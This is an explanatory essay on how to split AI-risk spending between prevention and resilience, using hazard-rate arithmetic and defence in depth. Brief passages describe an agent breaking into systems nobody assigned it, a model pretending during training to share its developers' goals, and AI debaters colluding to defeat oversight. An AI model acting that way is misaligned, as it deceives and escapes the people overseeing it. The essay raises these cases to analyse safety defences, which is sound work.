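# Prevention and resilience spending against AI risk, and how the expected length of the danger changes the balance

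## What are prevention and resilience, and what would it mean for AI danger to end?

Prevention and resilience are two ways of spending money to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Prevention makes a dangerous AI failure less likely, while resilience helps a society withstand a failure and recover from it. "Failure" covers both deliberate misuse, such as criminals using an AI system to attack a hospital, and accidents in which a system acts against its developers' intentions.

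Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for both prevention and resilience from limited budgets. How they should divide the money depends on how likely failures are, how bad they would be and how well each measure works. It may also depend on how long the danger lasts. Some people who study AI risk expect the danger to last years or decades and end once somebody makes advanced AI reliably safe. Others expect it to last as long as capable AI systems exist, much as people who live below sea level always face a danger of flooding.

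### Prevention, response, resilience and recovery

Suppose a company finds that a model it has trained gives expert help with breaking into computer networks. Withholding the model is prevention. Suppose the company instead releases the model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, and one copy starts breaking into systems that nobody told it to touch. Cutting off the agent's computing power is response, which means stopping a failure already under way from growing. If engineers do this too late, and the agent has wiped a hospital network's records, the staff have to rebuild them from backups. Their ability to do so is recovery capacity, the part of resilience that restores lost functions. Recovery capacity also includes stockpiles, spare equipment and trained people.

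Resilience includes more than recovery. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For cyberattacks that use AI, their example of resisting is requiring a second proof of identity at login. Absorbing means splitting a network into segments and automatically shutting down the infected ones while backup systems carry the critical work. Recovering means restoring data from offline copies without paying a ransom, and adapting includes reporting incidents to improve later defences. They caution that most such measures are largely untested against AI harms.

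In this definition, "resist" overlaps with prevention. Bengio and colleagues count as resistance any measure that reduces the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs, and prevention also reduces likelihood. For example, DNA suppliers can screen each requested sequence and refuse the dangerous ones. This makes an AI-assisted biological attack less likely, so a budget officer could classify it as either prevention or resilience. One workable test is where the measure acts. Withholding a model acts on the AI system, while screening acts on the society around it and keeps working when another company's model leaks. By that test, screening is resilience with a preventive effect. Automatic shutdown also fits two categories, since Bengio and colleagues list it under absorption although its purpose is to halt an attack in progress, which is response.

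Other writers use "resilience" much more narrowly. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, studied only risks of human extinction. In their scheme, prevention keeps a catastrophe from striking, response keeps it from reaching global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. They acknowledge that the boundaries between these layers are not crisp, and that their usage is narrower than the United Nations' definition, which resembles that of Bengio and colleagues. The hospital's backups would hardly count as resilience in their sense. Advice to "invest in resilience" can therefore mean building underground refuges in one text and improving login security in another. The broad sense suits AI better, because many of the failures at issue fall far short of threatening the species.

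Both groups recommend defence in depth, which means several layers of protection arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In dividing a fixed budget, the most important consideration is how the layers' chances of failing multiply.

### Danger from a step and danger from a state

How long a danger lasts depends on where it comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished step risk, the danger of making a change, from state risk, the danger of remaining in a situation. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

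An asteroid strike is a state risk. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk begins when a transition begins, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

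That classification fits one momentous transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in almost every field). It fits less well with systems already in daily use. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. The economist Li Gan allows for both cases in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast AI companies should proceed. One part of the danger grows with every month that an AI model of a given capability is in the world, since a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' wishes the longer it runs. The other part grows with every gain in capability, however quickly the company makes it. Gan compares the first part to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and the second to the danger of each stretch climbed.

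The difference has practical consequences. If companies slow down, they spread the same climb over more months, so the step risk stays the same and the state risk grows. If they pause, the step risk disappears while the pause lasts and the state risk carries on. (Gan's model also lets safety research during the extra months reduce both, which is the usual reason for wanting a pause.)

A long series of small risky steps can look much like a risky state. Suppose AI companies release five new models a year and each release carries a 1% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is then about 4.9% in every year that the releases continue. A budget office could treat this as a standing danger of 5% a year, as long as it remembered that stopping the releases would end the danger. Stopping releases would not end a danger from models already in circulation.

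### How the chance of failure builds up

The standard measure of an ongoing danger is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a failure happens, given that it has not happened yet. Multiplying the hazard rate h by the number of years T overstates the chance of failure over that period, because it counts danger in later years even in cases where the failure has already happened. At 5% a year, multiplication gives a 100% chance of failure after 20 years, which is too high.

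The correct sum works with the chance of survival. Cut each year into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − h/n, and the chance of getting through all of them over T years is (1 − h/n) multiplied by itself nT times. As the slices become shorter, that product approaches e^(−hT), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

chance of failure within T years = 1 − e^(−hT)

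At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of failure is 22% after 5 years (where hT is 0.25), 63% after 20 years, and 99% after 100 years. The 5% rate is illustrative, and the table shows results for other rates.

| Hazard rate | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% a year | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 20% a year | 63% | 98% | almost 100% |

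The figure 63% appears three times because the total risk depends only on the annual rate multiplied by the number of years. Five years at 20% a year carry the same total risk as a century at 1% a year.

Hazard rates can change over time. The chance of failure is then 1 − e^(−H), where the cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazards in every period. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe about 11%. His main scenario uses an illustrative 75% chance of irreversible loss of human control, taken from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The 75% applies to an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all mental work. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which a hazard of 5% a year would take nearly 28 years to reach.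 Although the totals are equal, it is hard to believe that a planner with 18 months should buy the same things as a planner with 28 years.

### A passage or a permanent condition

People who expect the danger to end often speak of an acute risk period, a limited stretch of unusually high danger. The entry *Acute Risk Period* on the forum LessWrong defines it as the period of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, for example through nuclear war or an AI that quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. According to the entry, the period would end once humanity became technologically mature and spread so widely that no single act could destroy everyone. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, claim that several future technologies could be used to end it sooner. One reader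 quoted in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* guessed that they meant emulating human brains on computers and enhancing human intelligence.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a version of the same picture by comparing humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying is small on any one day but keeps mounting. Surgery is far more dangerous on the day, but many healthier years follow if it succeeds. In his model, the yearly chance of dying drops to a much lower constant level after a successful launch of superintelligence, which could also help counter other threats such as new biological weapons. He grants that there may be a continuous series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but thinks the reasoning should still apply.

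The AI Futures Project's latest proposal also treats the danger as a period to get through. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord holds that humanity would be safe once it reached existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Staying low is the more important part of the definition. *What Is Existential Security?* (Aird, 2020) sets out Ord's arithmetic. If humanity cut existential risk to 1% a century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average and then succumb. If it instead kept reducing the risk by a tenth in every later century, it would have a better than 90% chance of never succumbing.

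This follows from the formula for cumulative hazard. The series 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on never stops, but its sum never exceeds 10%. For planning purposes, danger can therefore "end" without ever reaching zero, as long as all the hazard still to come adds up to little. Aird points out that a tiny constant rate would also suffice, since one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

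Staying in Ord's safe place takes continued effort, however. He wants humanity to escape the immediate danger first and then build lasting safeguards, including greater general resilience to catastrophe. He hopes that a constant level of effort could keep lowering the risk, because good institutions and a better understanding of risk protect many centuries at once, and because humanity may run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

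On the rival view, no one can count on the danger ending, so society has to keep managing AI as it does fire or infectious disease. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release can't be undone. Users can then remove the built-in protections, and if a model turns out to be dangerous, it remains so for as long as people can run copies. Other harms arise only when AI systems interact with one another and with hospitals, markets or power grids, and no developer can foresee them all.

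Some dangers from AI could end while others continue, so it is useful to ask which ones would end. Solving the problem of keeping superintelligence under human control would remove the largest danger, but fraud and attacks on hospitals could continue every year.

### Failures with and without a recovery

A failure is survivable if people can repair the damage and carry on. Extinction is unsurvivable, and so is permanent loss of human control over AI, which by definition allows no recovery. Ord's category of existential catastrophe also includes a collapse of civilisation or an oppressive order from which humanity never escapes. It is hard to know in advance whether a collapse would be permanent, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an open and important question. They also point out that a hostile AI would be an especially hard case, because an agent trying to leave no survivors could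 anticipate people's plans for surviving and act against them.

The hazard rate means something different for survivable and unsurvivable failures. At 5% a year, a society would go through five survivable failures in a century on average, and it could use the same backups and trained staff each time. If the failure were unsurvivable, it could happen only once, and the society would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the end of the century.

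Policy writers now routinely mention the two kinds of spending together. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported on recommendations for governments that present improving model safety directly and boosting societal resilience as alternative ways to make automated AI research safer. A common view is that if the danger never ends, a prudent society should put more of its money into coping with failures, because some failure will eventually get past every attempt at prevention. This argument seems right for hospitals but much weaker for extinction, and it leaves out the cost of maintaining the defences over all those years. Does expecting the danger to last indefinitely shift money towards resilience, and if so, under what conditions?

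## How should money be divided between defences when the period of danger is fixed?

In the simplest version of the budget problem, a planner has one sum of money to spend over a chosen period, such as the years to 2100, and wants to make one disaster as unlikely as possible by the end. This version leaves out how long the danger lasts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worked through it for human extinction, with prevention, response and resilience (in their narrow sense) as the layers of defence.

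### Halving the chance of disaster

The chance that a threat gets past all three layers and causes extinction within the period is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, then p is 1%.

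Halving any one of these numbers halves p, whatever the other two are. Cutting c by ten percentage points, from 20% to 10%, halves p, but cutting g by ten points, from 50% to 40%, lowers p by only a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare proportional changes rather than percentage points, and to ask which of the three chances they can halve the most times with their budget.

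They apply this to a large asteroid. Astronomers could find it early and deflect it, which lowers c, and governments could secure food production, which lowers e. But if the asteroid strikes, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Cutting a probability from nearly 100% to 50% is often much harder than halving a small one. The money should therefore go to prevention and resilience, and none to response.

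The most worrying threats are those with a realistic chance of getting past every layer, because a tiny chance of getting past any one layer makes p tiny. Spending against a very worrying threat can still be a poor use of money if each halving of p is expensive.

### Why a split can be best

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities can, on its own, be a reason to concentrate money on one layer rather than spread it. Suppose two layers each fail 50% of the time, and every $1bn takes ten percentage points off the failure rate of whichever layer receives it. Spending $4bn on one layer leaves a 10% × 50% = 5% chance that both fail, while splitting it equally leaves 30% × 30% = 9%. Concentrating is better here because ten points are a fifth of 50% but half of 20%, so each billion spent on the same layer cuts the risk by a larger proportion than the one before.

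Splitting the money is worthwhile because each layer has diminishing returns. Once a planner has made the easy improvements in one layer, the next improvement there costs more than an easy one in another. As an invented example, suppose the first halving costs $1bn for resilience, $2bn for response and $4bn for prevention, and each further halving in a layer costs twice as much as the last.

A planner with $17bn should keep buying the cheapest halving available. The first costs $1bn and is in resilience. The next two cost $2bn each, one in resilience and one in response, and the three after that cost $4bn each, one in each layer. This uses up the $17bn, with $7bn going to resilience, $6bn to response and $4bn to prevention. The six halvings make p 64 times smaller. The next halving would cost $8bn in every layer, so moving money between layers would not help.

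We can compare other splits if money can also buy part of a halving. When each halving of a layer's chance of failing costs twice as much as the one before, spending x on that layer divides the chance by 1 + x/a, where a is the price of the first halving.

| Resilience | Response | Prevention | p becomes smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7bn | $6bn | $4bn | 64 |
| $5.7bn | $5.7bn | $5.7bn | 62 |
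| $9bn | $8bn | nothing | 50 |
| $17bn | nothing | nothing | 18 |
| nothing | $9.5bn | $7.5bn | 17 |
| nothing | nothing | $17bn | 5 |

An equal split does almost as well as the best one, which is useful because planners seldom know the prices. Leaving out the most expensive layer does fairly little harm, but leaving out the cheapest is a serious mistake, and a planner who doesn't know which layer is cheapest can avoid it by funding them all.

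The best split also depends on the size of the budget. A budget of $1bn or less should go entirely to resilience. Response should receive money only once the budget passes $1bn, and prevention only once it passes $5bn. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the same general point, that defence in depth tends to be best only for those with a relatively large total budget. A small charitable foundation might therefore be right to fund a single layer, particularly if governments already pay for the others.

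If every halving cost the same, the best split would put the whole budget into the cheapest layer, however large the budget. At $1bn per halving, spending $17bn on resilience would halve p 17 times, making it about 131,000 times smaller. Real defences are unlikely to improve like this.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. They don't estimate what it would cost to halve the risk at each layer, so the conclusion depends on their judgement that returns diminish and budgets are big enough. It also doesn't favour any layer over the others. If the first halving cost $1bn for prevention and $4bn for resilience, swapping those costs would also swap how much of a $17bn budget each should get.

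### Making a loss smaller instead of less likely

Extinction is a loss of fixed size, so in that calculation all three layers work by making it less likely. After a survivable failure, resilience can also make the loss smaller. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm does, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. In their terms, prevention is self-protection and recovery capacity is mostly self-insurance.

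The halving rule also applies to a planner who cares about the average loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its size. Halving either one halves the average. But spending on prevention reduces the money that resilience saves, and vice versa. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $10bn, cutting the chance to 5% saves $500m on average. If good backups have already reduced the damage to $2bn, the same cut in probability saves only $100m.

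A cautious planner may care about the worst outcomes as well as the average. Ehrlich and Becker noticed that self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, doesn't make the loss any smaller if it happens, and the money is gone either way. Consider a city with $200m and a 50% chance of an attack on its hospitals that would cost $100m. It could spend $20m on prevention and cut the chance to 30%, or spend $20m on backups and cut the damage to $60m. The city ends up with $150m on average whether it chooses prevention, backups or neither. But after an attack, it has $100m left if it did nothing, $80m if it paid for prevention and $120m if it paid for backups.

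So caution can favour resilience even when prevention is equally good on average. This applies only to failures that leave survivors who can benefit from what remains.

Ehrlich and Becker also studied how both kinds of spending interact with insurance bought from a company. Insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, meaning that more of one reduces demand for the other, because both leave the buyer better off when the loss happens. But insurance and self-protection can be complements, meaning that having one encourages the other. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, Courbage (2001) used a different theory of choice under risk, in which people give some probabilities more weight than others, and found that insurance and self-protection could still be either complements or substitutes.

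The difference depends largely on whether insurers charge less to customers who take precautions. If hospitals that require a second proof of identity at login pay lower premiums, a hospital that wants insurance has an extra reason to introduce the check. If the insurer can't observe logins, every hospital pays the same premium, and an insured hospital has less reason to introduce it.

Public money could have similar effects. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extended Ehrlich and Becker's distinction from individuals to countries and their security. A government fund that repaid all victims of AI failures, whatever precautions the AI companies had taken, would resemble insurance at a fixed price. It would help people recover, but companies that expected it to pay in their place might spend less on prevention. A fund that charged careless companies more would avoid much of this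 problem.

Money spent on one layer of defence can make another weaker or stronger. The formula p = c × g × e leaves out these interactions when used as a guide to spending, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow the spread of disease but also slow research on a treatment.

### When the layers fail together

A more serious problem arises when the same cause defeats several layers. The formula still holds, because g and e are chances given that the earlier layers have failed. But planners may measure each layer separately and multiply the results as though the layers were independent.

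Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much assuming that defences fail independently can overstate their combined safety. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. A single technique that failed 1% of the time would then fail a tenth as often as all ten combined.

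Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that nine threats in ten are ordinary, and that prevention, response and resilience each independently let through 10% of these. The tenth comes from an AI system capable enough to get past all three. Each layer then fails against 19% of all threats. About 10.1% of threats get past all three layers, compared with the roughly 0.7% found by multiplying the three failure rates together. The threats that get past prevention are disproportionately the capable ones, so response fails against 57% of them, and resilience fails against 93% of those that get past response too.

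The best use of money changes as well. Halving every layer's failure rate against ordinary threats would lower the total only from 10.1% to 10.0%. A measure that stopped half of the capable systems and did nothing else would lower it to about 5.1%.

Layers can also share a weakness without any adversary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion meant that taxiing planes had to share a route with planes taking off. They also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on computers. For AI, a similar mistake would be to rely on one company's model to write a hospital's software, watch its network for intruders and guide the repairs after an attack. A single flaw in the model could then weaken prevention, response and recovery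 at once.

Several of the main techniques for making AI systems safe seem to share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven general conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI. One rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from a second AI, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend that it shared its developers' goals, or if judging an answer turned out to be nearly as hard as producing it. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all their failure conditions, because they adjust a model in similar ways after the same initial training.

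More varied combinations look better. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the systems colluded. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion. Dung and Mai think that combining the two methods could avoid almost all of the failure conditions on their list, if debate can be made to work in practice. Both methods remain vulnerable if a model draws the wrong lessons from its safety training and behaves differently in new situations.

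Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They reasoned about which conditions would defeat each technique and did not measure how often techniques fail together. All seven techniques are forms of prevention, so the analysis doesn't show how prevention, response and resilience overlap. It does support spending on a variety of techniques. If an existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding a less reliable one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% risk.

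By the same reasoning, resilience has an advantage not reflected in its price. Offline backups and stockpiled medicines don't depend on how a company trained its model, so they may survive whatever defeated prevention. The advantage shrinks when the threat is a capable system that deliberately attacks the backups too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that fixing weaknesses behind many threats at once, such as poor international cooperation, might deserve money before any individual layer of defence. They leave open which of these uses is best.

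### Counting the smaller catastrophes

Another objection, from a commenter on an online forum, is that society uses the earlier layers more often. Prevention matters for every catastrophe, while the ability to survive a global catastrophe matters only when one happens, which is rare. Planners who care about all the lives at stake, and not only about extinction, may want to spend more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience.

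Suppose that c, g and e are all 10%, and that a local catastrophe kills a million people, a global one kills a billion and extinction kills eight billion. The expected toll is then about 17 million deaths. Halving any of the three probabilities reduces the chance of extinction equally, but halving c or g saves about 8.5 million lives, while halving e saves only 3.5 million, because a global catastrophe still kills a billion people when extinction is avoided. On these figures, a planner should be willing to pay about 2.4 times as much to halve c as to halve e.

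Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was only about extinction, and agreed that society as a whole should lean further towards response and especially prevention. The remaining disagreement is about how bad extinction is. If its toll includes all future generations, it is far larger than eight billion, and the three halvings become almost equally valuable again. The objection is also weaker against resilience in the broad sense, since hospitals can use the same backups in small failures as in large ones.

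All of these calculations give the chance of disaster by a date the planner chose beforehand. Halving c halves p whether that date is five or fifty years away. The planner also spends the budget once, without considering how many years each defence will keep working, so duration plays no part in the split of $7bn, $6bn and $4bn.

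## How does a longer period of danger change the value of each kind of spending?

A longer period of danger makes a defence useful for more years, provided that it keeps working. Suppose a country faces a 5% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals, and each attack does $1,000m of damage. The government can make a one-off payment for a backup system that cuts the damage from every attack by 20%. How much it should be willing to pay depends on how long the attacks remain possible and how quickly the system goes out of date.

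### What a lasting measure is worth

The calculation that follows is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from a published study. It needs six quantities:

- h is the hazard rate, here 5% a year.
- L is the loss from one failure, here $1,000m.
- s is the share of that loss which the measure saves when it is new, here 20%.
- r is the discount rate, the rate at which a saving loses value the further off it is, here 3% a year.
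- δ (delta) is the depreciation rate, the share of the measure's protective value that disappears each year.
- T is the number of years the danger lasts.

A new backup system saves h × s × L on average, which is $10m a year. That saving shrinks as time passes. After t years the system keeps only e^(−δt) of its original protection, and a dollar saved t years from now is worth only e^(−rt) dollars today. Savings at time t therefore have a present value of h × s × L × e^(−(r+δ)t) a year. Adding them up from now until the danger ends gives

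value = h × s × L × (1 − e^(−(r+δ)T)) / (r + δ)

The last part of the formula, (1 − e^(−(r+δ)T)) / (r + δ), converts a depreciating defence into an equivalent number of years of full protection. If the system depreciates at 2% a year and the danger lasts five years, it provides the equivalent of 4.4 years and is worth $44m. If the danger never ends, it provides the equivalent of 20 years and is worth $200m.

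| Depreciation rate | Danger lasts 5 years | Danger lasts 20 years | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $44m | $126m | $200m |
| 10% a year | $37m | $71m | $77m |
| 30% a year | $24m | $30m | $30m |

The slow-wearing system is worth four and a half times as much against an endless danger as against a five-year one. The system that depreciates at 30% gains only about a quarter, because it delivers four-fifths of its lifetime benefit in the first five years. (The losses compound continuously, so a rate of 30% takes away about 26% of the protection in the first year.)

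A higher discount rate has the same effect as faster wear, since r and δ enter the formula only as a sum. A government that didn't discount the future would value the slow-wearing system at $48m for five years of danger and $500m for endless danger. At a discount rate of 10%, the values would be $38m and $83m. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about how much a long danger should change the budget, because they use different discount rates.

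The formula also assumes that the country recovers after each attack, that the chance of another stays at 5% a year, and that attacks don't become more damaging. All three assumptions fail for some of the dangers people fear most.

### Why prevention gains as much as resilience

Suppose the government instead pays for a safety technique that AI companies build into their models and that makes attacks 20% less likely. This reduces h rather than L, but the average saving is still 5% × 20% × $1,000m, or $10m a year. If the technique and the backup system lose effectiveness at the same rate, they have the same value for every T.

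The five attacks expected over a century would cost $5,000m before discounting. Preventing one attack in five would save $1,000m, and so would making each of the five a fifth less damaging. Prevention that stops one attack in five stops more attacks the longer they continue, so the near-certainty that one will eventually get through doesn't by itself favour resilience.

*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) also models an organisation that pays separately to reduce the probability of a loss and its size. The two kinds of spending can affect each other's price. If they compete for the same technical staff, buying more of one makes the other more expensive, and if they share the cost of a new computer system, each becomes cheaper. These effects could favour either kind of spending, but they do not depend on how long the danger lasts.

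The length of the danger does affect the choice between measures that wear out at different speeds. Suppose one measure costs $60m and depreciates at 2% a year, while another costs $20m and depreciates at 30%, and each saves $10m a year when new. If the danger lasts five years, the slow-wearing measure returns 74 cents per dollar and the fast-wearing one returns $1.22. If the danger never ends, the slow-wearing measure returns $3.33 and the fast-wearing one $1.52. The slow-wearing measure is the better buy if the danger lasts about 12 years or more.

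A longer danger moves money towards the defences that wear out more slowly, which could be either resilience or prevention. It favours resilience if a backup system outlasts a filter that catches known attacks, but prevention if a training technique that keeps working on more powerful models outlasts a set of emergency software tools. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how fast real defences wear out, and that has to be measured.

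In Gan's model of AI development, safety research is a form of prevention that can last, because it adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard from the current AI model and every later one. In his main scenario, a month of research at the company's usual level removes 8.3% of all the hazard still to come. A year-long pause in which companies move their computing power from capability research to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the knowledge keeps its value, but by 42 points if half of it becomes useless as AI models grow more capable.

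Gan also compares a danger that ends with the 18-month sprint to top-expert AI with one that continues afterwards, keeping the total chance of catastrophe without regulation at 75% in both cases. Five of the six rules he studies lower the risk by more when the danger continues. A rule that makes companies do AI research with older models lowers it by 30 percentage points instead of 7, because safety knowledge gained late in the sprint also protects people throughout the period that follows. The sizes are only illustrative, but all six rules are forms of prevention, so the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that lasting danger favours resilience.

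### Spending that has to be repeated

Some defences, such as a team that watches hospital networks for intruders, protect people only while somebody pays for them. Suppose such a team costs $5m a year and saves $10m a year on average. If the danger lasts five years, the present value of the cost is $23m and that of the savings is $46m. If the danger never ends, the cost is $167m and the savings are $333m. The cost and savings grow in proportion, so the team returns $2 per dollar however long the danger lasts.

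When spending recurs at k a year, the return is (h × s × L) / k, which doesn't depend on T. A government can therefore decide whether to pay for the team this year based only on how dangerous this year is, without knowing whether attacks will continue for another five years or fifty. If the hazard rate fell below 2.5% a year, the team would save less than it cost and the government should disband it.

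This applies to a government that raises new money every year, but a charitable foundation may have only a fixed sum. With $100m, it could pay for the team throughout a five-year danger and have $77m left, but it could not pay for the team forever, which would take $167m at a 3% return. A foundation that expects the danger to be endless therefore has a reason to prefer lasting measures, whether they count as prevention or resilience.

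Fast-wearing measures can also last if somebody keeps renewing them. If the government continuously restores the protection lost from the $20m measure, which depreciates at 30% a year, and does so at the original price, upkeep costs $6m a year. Against an endless danger, the purchase and upkeep together cost $220m and save $333m. That is a return of $1.52 per dollar, the same as without upkeep, so renewal extends the protection but doesn't change the rate of return. For the $60m measure, upkeep costs only $1.2m a year, and the return stays at $3.33 per dollar.

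Endless danger can justify far more total spending without changing the best use of each extra dollar. A measure that wears out quickly is still worth buying if it returns more than it costs, but it becomes a permanent item in the budget.

### Measures that take time to build

Many defences also take years to put in place. If the backup system takes three years to build, the savings begin three years later and the danger has three fewer years left to run. The value becomes

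value = h × s × L × e^(−3r) × (1 − e^(−(r+δ)(T−3))) / (r + δ)

for any danger longer than three years. This assumes that the government pays at the start and that the system begins to wear out only once it is complete.

| Slow-wearing system (δ = 2%) | Danger lasts 5 years | Danger lasts 20 years | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready at once | $44m | $126m | $200m |
| Takes 3 years to build | $17m | $105m | $183m |

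The delay removes about three-fifths of the value against a five-year danger but less than a tenth against an endless one. In the five-year case, a slow-wearing system is worth $44m and a fast-wearing one $24m if both are ready at once. If only the slow-wearing system takes three years to build, its value drops to $17m and the fast-wearing one becomes the better choice at equal prices. A system that takes three years to build is worth nothing against Gan's 18-month sprint.

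Prevention also needs lead time. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the most capable model would be about 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company puts all its computing power into safety research, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. A regulator who started when the sprint was half over would fail unless the company also slowed down.

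This is a reason to buy lasting measures early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, compares ways to support safety research during the sprint. At its standard safety budget, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on gives nearly all the benefit of the more complicated schemes.

Safety knowledge can become outdated, which is a reason to delay a pause, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems. If half of safety knowledge becomes useless during the sprint, Gan finds that the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to about month two, with a negligible gain. The best time moves to month nine only if stronger models also make safety research three times as productive. The later pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points rather than 45. The gain is small because a company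 that waits leaves people less protected in the meantime.

### Planners who want to be nearly sure

One way of judging risk does favour resilience as the danger lengthens. Banks and insurers often use Value-at-Risk, the loss they expect not to exceed with a chosen level of confidence. At 90% confidence, the measure leaves out any disaster with less than a 10% chance of happening, however large. Chong shows that an organisation using this measure should never combine prevention and resilience spending. It should either push the probability of disaster just below the threshold, reduce the size of the loss, or do nothing.

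Chong's model covers a single period, but by the same logic, prevention has to achieve more as the period grows longer. Suppose the government will accept a 10% chance of any attack during the whole period of danger. If the danger lasts five years, the hazard rate can be at most 2.1% a year, so prevention has to cut the original 5% by 58%. If the danger lasts 20 years, prevention has to cut it by 89%, and if it lasts a century, by 98%. At some point the government can't afford the next cut, or nobody knows how to make it. It then has to assume that an attack will happen and spend its money on reducing the damage.

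This seems to be the best case for the common claim that lasting danger favours resilience, but it depends on a questionable way of counting. Reducing the expected number of attacks in a century from five to one would count as no improvement under the 10% rule, because at least one attack would still be likely. Chong also studied a stricter measure, Tail Value-at-Risk, which averages the worst outcomes instead of applying a cut-off to them. Under that measure, combining prevention and resilience can be best.

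### Failures that nobody survives

The formula for the backup system adds up repeated losses, so it doesn't apply to human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, which can happen only once. For those, the important quantity is the chance that the failure never happens.

If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant, humanity's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero over time, however low the risk is. At 0.5% a year, humanity would have a 61% chance of lasting a century and a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. The planner modelled in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would accept a one-off extinction risk from advanced AI if it were below 0.28%, but would never accept a continuing risk that rose with people's consumption.

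Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough, as in Ord's series of shrinking risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) states that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over all future time, is finite. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.5% a year and halves every 20 years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.005 × 20 / ln 2, or about 0.144 (ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693). The chance of never suffering the failure is e^(−0.144), or about 87%.

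*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) defines "years at risk" as the number of years at today's level of danger that would be as risky as the entire future. If the hazard rate halves every 20 years, an endless future is as risky as about 29 years at today's level.

Cumulative hazard can grow without limit even if the hazard rate approaches zero. Suppose the rate again starts at 0.5% and halves after 20 years, but each further halving takes twice as long as the one before. The rate then falls too slowly for the cumulative hazard to level off.

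| Hazard rate, starting at 0.5% a year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Halves, with each halving taking twice as long as the last | 84% | 68% | 0% |
| Halves every 20 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

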